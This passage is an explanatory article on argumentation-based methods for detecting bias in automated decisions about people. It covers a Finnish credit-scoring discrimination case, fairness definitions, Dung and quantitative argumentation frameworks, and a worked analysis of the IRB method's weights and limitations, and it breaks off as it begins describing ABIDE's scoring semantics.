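# Argumentation-based methods for detecting bias in automated decision-making

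## What do bias, fairness and argument mean here?

Argumentation-based bias detection is a family of artificial intelligence techniques for examining decisions that software makes about people. Researchers lay out the reasons for and against a finding of bias as a graph, then calculate which reasons to accept. They use definitions of equal treatment that a computer can check, taken from research on algorithmic fairness. They also use rules from formal argumentation, a branch of logic and computer science, for working out which claims to accept when arguments conflict. Two published methods combine the two fields. *Identifying Reasons for Bias* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) proposed the method now known as IRB, and *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) proposed ABIDE, short for Argumentative Bias Detection by Debate.

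A Finnish credit case illustrates the kind of decision at stake. In July 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, who was trying to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* recounts that when he asked for a reason, the company first replied that it owed him no justification, and then that it had relied on a score from an outside service. The man had no payment defaults on record, and nobody had looked at his income. The service had awarded him points for his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, according to how common poor credit records were among people who shared them. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker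 of Swedish.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, published by the European Union's data protection board (EDPB). *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a case summary from the European network of equality bodies (Equinet), reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. *Supervision release 8 April 2026*, a review by Finland's financial supervisor (FIN-FSA), found that some lenders had still not assessed their scoring criteria against equality law.

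Anyone who audits a refusal like this one has to determine whether it was due to a protected attribute and show this in a way that others can check. The Finnish score was a sum of points for a few facts, so investigators could work out what a woman in the man's position would have scored. Even so, the ombudsman's investigation took more than a year. Many scoring models have far more inputs and no table of points, and an auditor may have only a file of applicants and the decisions they received.

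An automated decision-making system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people. When it only recommends, a person often makes the final decision. Until 2018, staff at Earnest, an American student lender, could override the model's recommendation on both approval and price, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled a case against the company in 2025. Such a system usually relies on a classifier, a function that takes a person's record and returns one of two labels, here favourable or unfavourable. The record is a list of attribute-value pairs such as (education, Bachelors) or (race, Black). In credit scoring, the model typically estimates the probability of default, and the lender refuses applicants who score above a chosen cut-off and lends to the rest.

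A protected attribute is a characteristic on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. The list varies from country to country. Britain's Equality Act 2010 names nine, including race, sex, age, disability, religion, pregnancy and being married. Mother tongue, which counted in the Finnish case, is not among them.

A system can still be biased when a protected attribute is left out of its inputs, because other inputs may be proxies for it, meaning unprotected attributes that closely track it. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. The Attorney General alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to lose points. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million to settle.

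Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, measured the effect of removing gender from a scoring model for car loans that a European bank issued between 2003 and 2009. Predictive accuracy barely changed because other inputs acted as proxies for gender. However, the proportions of men and women whom the model accepted changed to women's disadvantage. In the data, 1.3% of women had defaulted, compared with 1.82% of men, and without gender the model no longer fully reflected this difference. When the researchers also removed the inputs that correlated with gender, accuracy fell significantly. An auditor therefore cannot clear a system because it has no field for sex or race, or assume that deleting the field helped the people it was meant to protect.

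### Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals

The literature uses "bias" in a loose and a strict sense, and does not always distinguish them. *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning* (2024), by Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, defines bias as *unjustified* differences in predictions or decisions that are associated with people's demographic characteristics or life circumstances. Ayoobi and colleagues use the word for a gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions among similar people, which a program can compute. Such a gap is evidence of bias in the Financial Conduct Authority's sense, but it may have a good explanation, so someone still has to argue that it is unjustified.

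Group fairness is a family of criteria that compare outcomes or errors between groups. The simplest, statistical parity (also called demographic parity), requires that each group receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Other criteria compare errors, and the best-known dispute over errors concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will re-offend. Waller and colleagues cite an analysis which found that COMPAS wrongly marked black defendants as future re-offenders more often than white ones.

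A system can satisfy statistical parity and still spread its errors unequally between groups. For example, suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and assume for now that we know who would repay a loan.

| | Would repay | Would default | Approved | Good payers refused | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Group B | 25 | 75 | 40 | 0 of 25 (0%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |

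The lender approves 40% of each group, so statistical parity holds. But a good payer in group A has a one-in-five chance of being refused, while a good payer in group B has none. A lender with perfect foresight would approve the 50 good payers in group A, the 25 in group B, and no one else. Its error rates would be zero for both groups, but statistical parity would fail because the approval rates would differ by 25 percentage points. Which lender is fair depends on whether one thinks the difference in repayment is a legitimate ground for a difference in lending, which cannot be determined from the approval and error rates.

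Statistical parity can also be calculated from the decisions alone, while error rates require the true outcomes, and a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues point out that the data used to build credit models has the same gap, because it includes past borrowers but not applicants who were refused. IRB and ABIDE both compare decisions with other decisions, so neither needs the missing outcomes.

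Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) objected that group rates give little information about any one applicant. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, they responded by developing individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions. Their version uses two measures of distance, one between people and one between the decisions they get. The system is fair if, for every pair of people, the distance between their decisions is no greater than the distance between the people. For a job application, the distance between two candidates might include the difference in their years of experience, divided by the largest such difference in the data so that it falls between 0 and 1.

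The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) applies this to a small hiring sample in which men and women have the same success rate, 0.33, so statistical parity holds. But comparing the candidates in pairs shows that some outcomes differ by more than the candidates' qualifications do. One man, for example, did worse than women with comparable records. The reverse can also happen. A system that refuses every member of a group treats people within that group consistently, but the group as a whole gets nothing.

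The definition depends on what counts as "similar". Dwork and colleagues described the measure of distance between people as hypothetical and specific to the task, and assumed that someone would supply it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) lists this among the definition's difficulties, since people who count as alike for one purpose may not count as alike for another. An auditor who includes postcode in the comparison will compare a rural applicant with other rural applicants, and so will not notice that the lender penalises them all.

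Conditional demographic parity falls between the two families. It requires equal approval rates among people who share certain relevant characteristics, such as employed men and employed women with the same credit history. Adding more characteristics narrows the comparison, eventually to a handful of people who closely resemble one applicant. IRB and ABIDE work at about that scale. Each starts with a person under review and finds that person's neighbourhood, the most similar people in the data. IRB then searches for the attribute that distinguishes the person from neighbours who got the better decision, while ABIDE applies statistical parity within the neighbourhood.

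### Arguments that attack and defend

Suppose a lender refused a woman but approved most of the dozen men among her neighbours. The auditor has some evidence of bias, and the lender will have an answer to it. Formal argumentation deals with what to conclude from such an exchange.

Most of the field goes back to Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which set out to give a scientific account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Dung's argumentation framework is a graph in which each point is an argument and each arrow shows one argument attacking another. The arguments have no internal structure, so whether one is accepted depends only on the attacks.

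For the refused woman, take three arguments:

- *a*: The refusal was biased, because the lender approved most of the similar men.
- *b*: The men are not a fair comparison, because they had been in their jobs for longer.
- *c*: The lender's file has the wrong start date for the woman's job, and she has been in it as long as they have.

Suppose argument *b* attacks argument *a*, and argument *c* attacks *b*. When only *a* and *b* are considered, *a* is rejected. Once *c* is added, *b* is rejected and *a* is accepted again, even though *c* does not directly support *a*. This is called reinstatement.

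Dung defined the idea precisely. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set defends it, meaning that each of the argument's attackers is attacked by some member of the set. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. In the example, *a* alone is not admissible, because *b* attacks it and *a* does not attack *b*. The pair of *a* and *b* is not admissible either, because it is not conflict-free. The pair of *a* and *c* is admissible, because neither attacks the other and *c* attacks *b*, the only attacker.

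The grounded extension is the most cautious choice of which arguments to accept, and every framework has exactly one. The procedure for finding it first accepts every argument that has no attackers, then repeatedly adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, until a round adds nothing new. Here the first round accepts *c*, the second adds *a*, and the third adds nothing, so the grounded extension consists of *a* and *c*. In Dung's terms, it is the least fixed point of the function that takes a set of arguments and returns all the arguments acceptable with respect to that set.

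The verdict is provisional. If the lender produces a payslip that confirms its start date, the payslip adds a fourth argument, which attacks *c*. The procedure then accepts the payslip and *b*, which the payslip defends, and rejects *a*. A dispute over evidence should work this way, but the grounded extension reflects only the arguments that someone put in the graph. An auditor who never hears about the payslip will reach the opposite conclusion, even if the calculation is correct.

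Sometimes the procedure accepts no arguments. Dung's example is the Nixon diamond. Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. The two arguments attack each other, so neither is free of attackers and the grounded extension is empty. A less cautious reasoner can use what Dung called preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that cannot be enlarged without losing admissibility. The Nixon diamond has two, one for each side. Such a result doesn't help an auditor much, because it shows only that both the lender's and the applicant's positions can be defended.

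### Why researchers added numbers

Unequal treatment is a matter of degree, but Dung's framework doesn't represent degrees. If a lender approves 90% of the men in a neighbourhood, the auditor's argument is the same node with the same arrows whether the lender approves 88% of the women or 30%. The framework also doesn't distinguish between weak and strong objections. "You compared only a dozen people" is a reason for doubt, but in an unweighted graph it defeats the claim as completely as proof that the records are forged. And since attack is the only relation, a fact in favour of a claim can help it only by attacking one of its attackers.

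*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*, a retrospective on Dung's paper, surveys several of the many later extensions of the framework. The quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, combines two extensions, support and numerical weights. A QBAF is a graph with a finite set of arguments, one set of arrows for attacks, another for supports, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is how much credence the argument gets before anyone considers its attackers and supporters. It might come from data, such as the approval rate in a group, or from a convention. ABIDE gives the claim "there is a bias" a base score of 0, which puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges bias.

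A gradual semantics is a rule that computes each argument's strength from the base scores and the effects of its attackers and supporters. The usual procedure starts each strength at the argument's base score and then updates it. In most of these semantics, the update combines the current strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into a single balance for or against it, then moves the argument's strength up or down from its base score according to that balance. If the graph has no loops, one pass is enough, provided each argument is updated only after the strengths of its attackers and supporters are final. If the graph has loops, the program repeats the update until the strengths converge.

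Suppose the claim that a lender disadvantages women has a base score of 0. It has one supporter, an observed gap in approval rates, with a score of 0.4, and one attacker, the small sample size, with a score of 0.3. Under the semantics, or scoring rules, that Ayoobi and colleagues use, the claim's final score is slightly above 0. Weakening the attacker raises the final score, while strengthening it to 0.4 cancels out the support and returns the claim to its base score. This example illustrates two properties that researchers look for in a semantics. Balance means that equal attack and support leave an argument at its base score, and monotonicity means that a stronger attacker never raises its target's score and a stronger supporter never lowers it.

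Strengths are generally not probabilities, though they look like them. Two semantics can share both properties and still assign different strengths to the same argument in the same graph. A strength of 0.3 therefore means little unless the reader knows which semantics produced it and where the base scores came from.

IRB uses a graph similar to a QBAF, but it has no supports and puts numbers on the attacks as well as on the arguments. As in a QBAF, each argument starts with a score, and a gradual semantics calculates how much of that score remains after the attacks.

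### Argument schemes and critical questions

Nothing so far explains where the arguments come from. Those in the refused woman's case were invented, and an auditor with a grievance or a lender with a reputation to protect could invent others. Argument schemes bring some discipline to this step. A scheme is a standard pattern of reasoning with premises, a conclusion, and critical questions that can defeat an argument of that form.

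The retrospective on Dung's paper gives the example of witness testimony, where the premise is that a witness says something happened and the conclusion is that it did. People reason like this every day and are usually right to, but the conclusion does not follow with certainty, as it would in formal logic. The scheme therefore includes the question of whether the witness is mistaken. If she turns out to have been looking the other way, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, and nobody has to prove that the event never happened. The philosopher Douglas Walton, with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, compiled a large catalogue of such schemes.

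Critical questions are easy to represent in a graph, where the instance of the scheme becomes an argument and an unfavourable answer to a question becomes an attacker of that argument. Ayoobi and colleagues wrote their own scheme of this kind. Its premises are that, in a chosen neighbourhood, people outside the protected group get the favourable decision and people inside it do not, and its conclusion is that the protected group is at a disadvantage there. Its three critical questions are whether the neighbourhood is large enough, whether whoever chose it left out people who belong in it, and whether it contains a reasonable mix of both groups. In a QBAF the answers can be a matter of degree, so a somewhat small neighbourhood weakens the conclusion without ruling it out.

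A scheme fixes in advance what the two sides may argue about, which makes it harder to pick only the convenient comparisons but also limits the dispute. None of the three questions is about whether the lender had a good reason for the difference, so a graph that contains only these questions leaves out any such reason.

### What an argument graph can be a graph of

Published work on argumentation and machine learning uses similar-looking graphs for quite different purposes, and each purpose requires different evidence that a graph is correct.

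A graph can describe how a model computes. For a neural network, the nodes might represent the network's internal units, with attacks representing negative connections and supports representing positive ones. SpArX, an earlier system by some of the ABIDE researchers, produces argumentative explanations of neural networks. Such a graph is correct if it matches what happens inside the model, so checking it requires access to the model's internals.

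A graph can also explain a decision after the fact, and Waller and colleagues designed IRB for this purpose. Their method uses only people's recorded attributes and the labels the classifier gave them, without examining how the classifier works. The arguments are attribute-value pairs from the person under review and the neighbours, and the calculation picks out the pair that best accounts for the person's different label. The result describes a pattern in the decisions. Suppose the lender's model has no field for race but penalises a proxy for it, and the auditor's file does record race. The graph may then single out (race, Black), which would accurately describe the pattern even though race was not one of the model's inputs.

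ABIDE uses a graph to argue about whether a decision was biased. Its nodes are claims such as "this group is at a disadvantage among these hundred people" and "this neighbourhood is too small to count", and the strength of the topmost claim is the finding. Ayoobi and colleagues contrast this with debates between AI models in which a separate judge, human or machine, decides the outcome. The debaters' arguments may justify that judge's verdict without having produced it. In ABIDE, the graph and its semantics determine the finding, so a person who disputes it can trace it to a particular score or attack and object to that.

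## How can an argument graph show which attribute counted against one person?

When a lender refuses one applicant but approves several similar people, the natural place to look for a reason is in how the applicant differs from them. For each person under review, IRB builds a small graph of attribute-value pairs, weakens the person's values that approved neighbours do not share, and reports the weakest as the reason for the refusal. Waller describes the intended user, in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2023), edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, as someone with a stake in a black-box system who has neither its training data nor its training algorithm. This user wants to know whether one person's decision was fair compared with the decisions that similar people got.

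The account below follows Waller and colleagues in applying the method to people who received the unfavourable decision. The method works equally well for a favourable decision.

### Choosing the neighbours

IRB needs a pool of people whose attributes are on file, and the auditor must know the decisions about them or be able to obtain those decisions from the classifier. From this pool, IRB takes the *k* people most similar to the person under review, as measured by Hamming distance, which is the number of attributes on which two people differ.

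The Hamming distance treats every difference as equally large, so numbers such as age must first be grouped into bands. The bands can be crude. In one data set that Waller and colleagues used, a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old both fall under "young or old" and count as the same age. Because the distances are whole numbers, ties are common, and the method chooses arbitrarily among people who tie for the last places.

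Waller and colleagues illustrate the method with six people from Adult, a set of American census records that fairness researchers often use. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Suppose that a lender approves anyone predicted to earn more than that. "Workclass" is the type of employer, and "HS-grad" means that the person's education ended with high school.

| | Workclass | Education | Race | Decision | Distance |
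|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person under review | Local-gov | Bachelors | Black | Refused | |
| Neighbour 1 | Private | Bachelors | White | Approved | 2 |
| Neighbour 2 | Local-gov | HS-grad | White | Approved | 2 |
| Neighbour 3 | Local-gov | Bachelors | White | Approved | 1 |
| Neighbour 4 | Private | Masters | White | Approved | 3 |
| Neighbour 5 | Local-gov | Masters | White | Approved | 2 |

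Most readers will suspect race from the table, because the lender approved other local government employees and other people with a bachelor's degree, and neighbour 3 matches the person in everything except race. The example is deliberately easy so that readers can check whether the calculation gives the same answer.

### Building the graph

The graph has one argument for each distinct attribute-value pair found among the person and the neighbours. This example has seven: two for workclass, three for education and two for race. Every argument starts with weight 1 because nobody knows yet which ones mattered. Waller and colleagues leave open whether a later version could base the starting weights on prior knowledge, such as how common a value is in the data.

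Attacks come only from neighbours who got a different decision from the person. For each such neighbour, IRB finds the attributes on which the neighbour and the person differ. All the neighbour's pairs then attack the person's value for each of those attributes. In symbols, write *e*₀ for the person, *eᵢ* for a neighbour, *f* for the classifier and *v*(*e*, *z*) for the value that *e* has for attribute *z*. The pair (*y*, *v*(*eᵢ*, *y*)) attacks the pair (*z*, *v*(*e*₀, *z*)) whenever

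*f*(*eᵢ*) ≠ *f*(*e*₀) and *v*(*eᵢ*, *z*) ≠ *v*(*e*₀, *z*).

Neighbour 1 works in the private sector and the person works in local government, so neighbour 1's three attribute-value pairs (Private, Bachelors and White) all attack Local-gov. They also attack Black, because neighbour 1 is White, but not Bachelors, which the two people share.

Waller and colleagues let all of a neighbour's pairs attack, not just the one that differs, because the refusal might have been due to several values in combination. This is why Bachelors attacks Local-gov even though both values belong to the person.

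In Dung's frameworks the arguments that survive are the ones to accept, whereas in IRB the weakest argument identifies the value that counted against the person. An attack on one of the person's values means that someone without that value was approved. A value that most approved neighbours share therefore receives few attacks and is a poor explanation for the refusal, while a value that none of them share is attacked by all of them and becomes the leading explanation.

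The strength of an attack is a proportion of the neighbours. For an attack by the pair (*y*, *w*) on the person's value for attribute *z*, it is

*π* = (number of neighbours who have *y* = *w* and differ from the person on *z*) / *k*.

Waller and colleagues took the idea from work on voting, with each neighbour casting votes against the values they do not share. Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex (2026), in *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks*, likewise list the share of supporting votes as one of the things that an attack's weight can stand for. The six people produce fifteen attacks:

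| Attacking pair | On Local-gov | On Bachelors | On Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Local-gov | | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Bachelors | 1/5 | | 2/5 |
| HS-grad | | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Masters | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| White | 2/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Total | 6/5 | 9/5 | 15/5 |

The entry for White on Bachelors, for example, is 3/5 because three of the five neighbours are White and have a different level of education. Local-gov and Bachelors attack each other, so the graph contains a loop and the weights take several rounds to settle.

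### From attacks to weights

IRB calculates the weights with the weighted h-Categorizer, a gradual semantics for graphs that contain only attacks. Each argument *a* begins at its starting weight *σ*(*a*), and every later round recalculates it from the previous round's weights:

*s*ₙ₊₁(*a*) = *σ*(*a*) / (1 + Σ *π*(*b*, *a*) · *s*ₙ(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all the attackers *b* of *a*. An argument with no attackers keeps its starting weight. A single attacker with weight 1 and strength 1 halves it. Further attackers lower it more, but no number of them can bring it to 0.

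An older version of the h-Categorizer covered only graphs without weights or loops. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues extended it to weighted arguments and graphs of any shape in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks* (2017), and compared it with two other rules they had devised. In one example, one argument has two attackers, each weakened by an attack on itself, and another has a single attacker at full weight. A rule based only on the strongest attacker scores the first argument higher, by 0.67 to 0.5. A rule that gives priority to the number of attackers scores the second higher, by 0.33 to 0.3. The h-Categorizer gives both 0.5 because it lets several weak attacks make up for one strong attack. This suits IRB, where the evidence against a value is usually spread over many partial attacks.

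Amgoud and colleagues also proved that the weights always converge, and that the limit is the only set of weights that stays the same from one round to the next. Their version put weights on arguments but not on attacks. For graphs with both, Waller and colleagues rely on a later convergence theorem by Amgoud, Doder and Vesic.

In practice, the program stops when no weight changes by more than a threshold, which Waller and colleagues set at 0.01. It then rounds the weights to two decimal places and reports the pair or pairs with the lowest weight.

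### The example worked through

Only the person's own three values have attackers, so Private, HS-grad, Masters and White stay at 1 throughout. Write *L* for the weight of Local-gov, *B* for Bachelors and *R* for Black. Inserting the strengths from the table gives three equations:

*L* = 1 / (2 + 0.2*B*)

*B* = 1 / (2.4 + 0.4*L*)

*R* = 1 / (3 + 0.6*L* + 0.4*B*)

In the equation for *L*, the 2 is the 1 from the formula plus the attacks by Private (0.4), Masters (0.2) and White (0.4). The remaining term is the attack by Bachelors, whose own weight is still to be found. The rounds go as follows:

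| Round | Local-gov | Bachelors | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.357 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.483 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 0.481 | 0.386 | 0.290 |

The weights fall too far in round 2, because Local-gov and Bachelors are still attacking at full weight. Once these two have been weakened they do less damage, and all three weights recover a little. Between rounds 3 and 4 no weight moves by as much as 0.01, so the program stops. (The stopping rule in the paper subtracts the old weight from the new one without taking the absolute value. Read literally, it would stop the program at round 2, since a large fall is a negative number. The weights that the paper prints show that the size of the change is meant.)

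One can also solve the equations directly by substituting the first into the second, which gives 0.48*B*² + 5*B* − 2 = 0. The only positive solution is *B* = 0.386, so *L* = 0.481 and *R* = 0.290. These values round to the 0.48, 0.39 and 0.29 that Waller and colleagues report for *L*, *B* and *R*. The weakest argument is (race, Black), and IRB gives it as the reason for the refusal.

The minimum possible weight depends on the number of attributes. With three attributes, the attacks on a value can add up to at most 3, so no weight can fall below 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. With twelve, the minimum is 1/13, about 0.08. The same pattern of decisions therefore gives lower weights in a dataset with more attributes, and only the order of the weights within one graph is informative.

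A simple count of the approved neighbours who differ from the person in each attribute gives the same order as the graph, with two differing in workclass, three in education and five in race. Each total in the table of attacks is the attribute's count divided by five and multiplied by three, because every neighbour who differs adds three pairs to the attack.

The graph differs from the count because the person's own values attack with less force once they have been weakened. A neighbour who shares few values with the person therefore attacks more strongly than one who shares many. Neighbour 3, who differs only in race, adds (1 + 0.48 + 0.39)/5, or 0.37, to the attack on Black, while neighbour 4, who shares nothing with the person, adds 0.6. This is not a problem in the example, because neighbour 4 attacks all three values equally and so does not single any out.

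In other cases it changes the answer. Suppose the file has five attributes and the lender approved all five neighbours. Three match the person in everything but race, and the other two share the person's race and nothing else. The equations then give 0.41 for race and 0.36 for each of the other four attributes. IRB would report those four, even though the lender approved three people who differed from the person only in race. Neighbours as different from the person as those two will seldom be among the nearest in a large file, but they may be in a small one.

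The choice of semantics seems to matter less. Waller and colleagues repeated their experiments with the quadratic energy model, another gradual semantics, and found the same weakest arguments for every person. This is not very surprising, because when every argument starts at 1 and there are no supports, both semantics lower an argument's weight according to the summed strength of the attacks on it.

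### What the three propositions guarantee

Waller and colleagues prove three general results about the final weights. The simplest is that any pair with a final weight below 1 belongs to the person under review. This is because attacks target only the person's own values, and only an attack can lower a weight. So if any weight has fallen, IRB cannot attribute the refusal to a value that only the neighbours have.

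Another proposition covers the case where the approved neighbours all differ from the person on a single attribute and everyone in the comparison has the same values for all the others. The person's value for that attribute is then the only one to lose weight and the only one IRB reports. If all five neighbours in the example had been White local government employees with bachelor's degrees, Black would have ended at 0.25 and the person's other two values at 1. Real neighbourhoods rarely meet these conditions, and the worked example does not. The proposition gives no guarantee when the approved neighbours differ from the person in several ways at once.

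The proposition with the most practical importance concerns people whose neighbours all got the same decision as they did. The graph then has no attacks, so every argument keeps its weight of 1 and IRB singles out no attribute, although strictly all the pairs in the graph tie for the lowest weight. Waller and colleagues interpret this as showing that the classifier treated the person consistently with similar people.

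Consistent treatment can still be discriminatory. If a lender refuses every Black applicant, and the people nearest to a refused Black applicant are all Black, the graph has no attacks and IRB detects no bias. Including race in the distance measure makes this more likely, because it places people of the same race one step closer together. In the test on the Adult data, 70% of the people under review had only refused neighbours. Waller and colleagues acknowledge the problem as a limitation of individual fairness in general. An auditor should not record this result as a finding of no bias, because there was no accepted neighbour to compare the applicant with.

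IRB has no minimum standard of evidence. If even one neighbour got the other decision and differs from the person in any recorded way, at least one value must fall below 1, and IRB outputs a reason. That reason may rest on a single mistaken approval.

### What the auditor can do without

IRB compares decisions only with other decisions, so it does not need true labels, such as whether borrowers repaid. Without those labels, however, it cannot show whether the approved neighbours deserved approval.

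The auditor also doesn't need the training data or the training algorithm. The pool of people can come from elsewhere, and Waller and colleagues used the part of each data set that they had held back for testing. They present this as an advantage over existing fairness measures, which they say require full access to the training data. That claim is too strong, since an auditor can calculate statistical parity from a list of decisions and group memberships.

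A clearer advantage of IRB is that nobody has to name the protected attributes in advance. Most group measures compare two groups that the auditor has chosen, whereas IRB treats all attributes alike and can identify any of them. In the Finnish credit case, it could have identified the applicant's mother tongue if the lender's file recorded it. An auditor who tested only the characteristics on the British list would have missed it.

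Because of this openness, IRB identifies reasons, but someone still has to decide whether they amount to bias. The weakest pair may be (race, Black) for one applicant and (education, HS-grad) for the next. IRB calculates both results in the same way, though a lender might defend the education result as proper.

IRB also cannot report an attribute that is missing from the data. Waller and colleagues motivate their method partly by noting that protected attributes may be unavailable, but if the data has no column for race, the graph has no argument about race. IRB could then at most report a proxy, such as a postcode, and the auditor would have to recognise it as one.

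### Refused neighbours strengthen attacks

An attack exists only if some neighbour with a different decision from the person's gives rise to it, but the formula for its strength counts every neighbour who has the attacking pair and differs from the person on the attribute under attack, whatever decision that neighbour got. This mismatch can change the result when neighbours received different decisions, though it makes no difference in the worked example, where the lender approved all five.

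Suppose that a lender approves anyone who works in the private sector or has a master's degree and refuses everyone else. Race plays no part. The person under review is the same as before, with these neighbours:

| | Workclass | Education | Race | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person under review | Local-gov | Bachelors | Black | Refused |
| Two neighbours | Private | Bachelors | Black | Approved |
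| One neighbour | Local-gov | Masters | White | Approved |
| Two neighbours | Local-gov | Bachelors | White | Refused |

The two refused neighbours are good evidence that race was not the reason, because they are White and match the person in every other respect. Yet they raise the strength of two attacks on Black from 1/5 to 3/5. The approved neighbour with the master's degree creates attacks on Black by Local-gov, Masters and White. The refused neighbours strengthen the attacks by Local-gov and White because they have both attributes and differ from the person in race. The final weights are 0.54 for Local-gov, 0.66 for Bachelors and 0.47 for Black, and IRB reports race as the reason for a decision in which it had no role.

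If the formula counted only neighbours who got a different decision, the weights would be 0.52 for Local-gov and 0.67 for both Bachelors and Black. The method would then report Local-gov, which is at least half of the true explanation. The published formula matches Waller and colleagues' description of it as the proportion of similar people with a particular differing pair, so leaving out this restriction may well be deliberate. But the omission works against the purpose of the comparison, and anyone implementing IRB should consider adding the restriction.

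### Combinations of attributes

IRB ranks attribute-value pairs one at a time, so it cannot directly express a bias against people who have two attributes together. In a hypothetical case, a lender refuses Black women and approves everyone else, and the file records only sex and race. The person under review is a Black woman, and the lender approved all four of her neighbours.

The reason IRB reports can change with the mix of neighbours, even when the lender's rule stays the same. If two of the neighbours are Black men and two are White women, (sex, Female) and (race, Black) tie at 0.56, and IRB reports both. An auditor might correctly guess that the combination was responsible. If all four neighbours are White men, the two pairs tie at 0.33 and IRB again reports both, but an auditor cannot tell from the data whether sex, race or both mattered. If the neighbours are three White women and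 one Black man, (race, Black) ends at 0.43 and (sex, Female) at 0.74, so IRB reports race alone, even though the lender approved a Black man.

Letting all of a neighbour's pairs attack was meant to account for combinations. This affects the weights, but the output still ranks pairs individually. In the technical report version of *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection*, Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues (2025) say that this focus on individual features explains why IRB scored zero on a model they built to refuse every Black woman.

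An auditor who suspects that sex and race counted against the person in combination could add a column to the file that records both. But everyone who differs from the person in either sex or race also differs in the new column. The combined value therefore receives at least as many attacks as either of its parts, and always ties with or ranks below them. IRB would report "Black woman" as a reason even when the lender had penalised race alone.

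## How can arguments about groups of similar people show a disadvantage?

IRB can give a reason for a refusal by citing a single approved neighbour, whereas ABIDE compares groups. The auditor names a protected group. The program then selects the people most like the person under review and calculates how often the classifier favoured those in the group and how often it favoured the rest. Ayoobi and colleagues treat these two rates as the starting point for a debate about whether the classifier is biased against the group.

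The graph has three layers. At the bottom, the two success rates support or attack the claim that the group is at a disadvantage in one neighbourhood. The middle layer holds objections to the neighbourhood itself, for example that it is too small. At the top, the results from several neighbourhoods of the same person support or attack a single claim of bias against the group. Each neighbourhood contributes seven arguments, however many attributes the file records, so a graph for two neighbourhoods has fifteen, including the bias claim. The graph has no loops, so it can be evaluated in one pass from bottom to top.

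ABIDE requires the auditor to name the group, so, unlike IRB, it cannot find an attribute that nobody thought to check. But the group can be a combination such as Black women, which IRB cannot report as a combination. A gap between Black women and everyone else would not show whether the lender penalised the combination or race alone. To find out, the auditor would have to repeat the comparison for Black men and for White women.

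### The local graph

Suppose a lender refused a woman, and the auditor takes the 100 applicants nearest to her in the file. Ayoobi and colleagues require a person's neighbourhood to include that person, so she is one of the 100. The neighbourhood contains 20 women, of whom the lender approved 10, and 80 men, of whom it approved 72. Write *p* for the protected group's success rate in the neighbourhood and *r* for everyone else's:

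*p* = 10/20 = 0.5

*r* = 72/80 = 0.9

A neighbourhood is *ε*-biased against the group if *r* − *p* = *ε* and *ε* is above 0. This one is 0.4-biased against women.

The local graph has four arguments. Two represent how well each group does, and each has its group's success rate as its base score. The other two are the possible conclusions, that women are disadvantaged here or that they are advantaged. Both conclusions start with a base score of 0, because there is no reason to believe either before considering the success rates.

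| Argument | Base score | Effect on "disadvantaged" | Effect on "advantaged" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women succeed here | *p* = 0.5 | Attacks | Supports |
| Others succeed here | *r* = 0.9 | Supports | Attacks |

The arrows follow the argument scheme described earlier. The more often women succeed, the harder it is to argue that they are at a disadvantage.

Comparing a group with everyone else can understate its disadvantage if "everyone else" includes other people whom the lender treats badly, because they lower the average. Suppose the lender approves half of Black applicants, half of Hispanic applicants and 90% of White applicants. In a neighbourhood with 20 Black, 40 Hispanic and 40 White applicants, the success rate of everyone who is not Black is 0.7. The gap between them and Black applicants is 0.2, half the gap between White and Black applicants.

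The refusal that prompted the audit is only one of the 20 decisions about women in this graph. An approved woman with nearly the same neighbours would get nearly the same graph. A strong result therefore shows that women similar to the refused applicant do worse than similar men, but not whether she was refused because of her sex.

### DF-QuAD and the gap in success rates

The program needs a gradual semantics to turn the graph into a finding. Ayoobi and colleagues discuss two in detail. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, by Rago, Toni and colleagues, introduced the simpler one, DF-QuAD. They designed it to replace an earlier rule for scoring answers in decision-support systems, under which strengths could jump abruptly.

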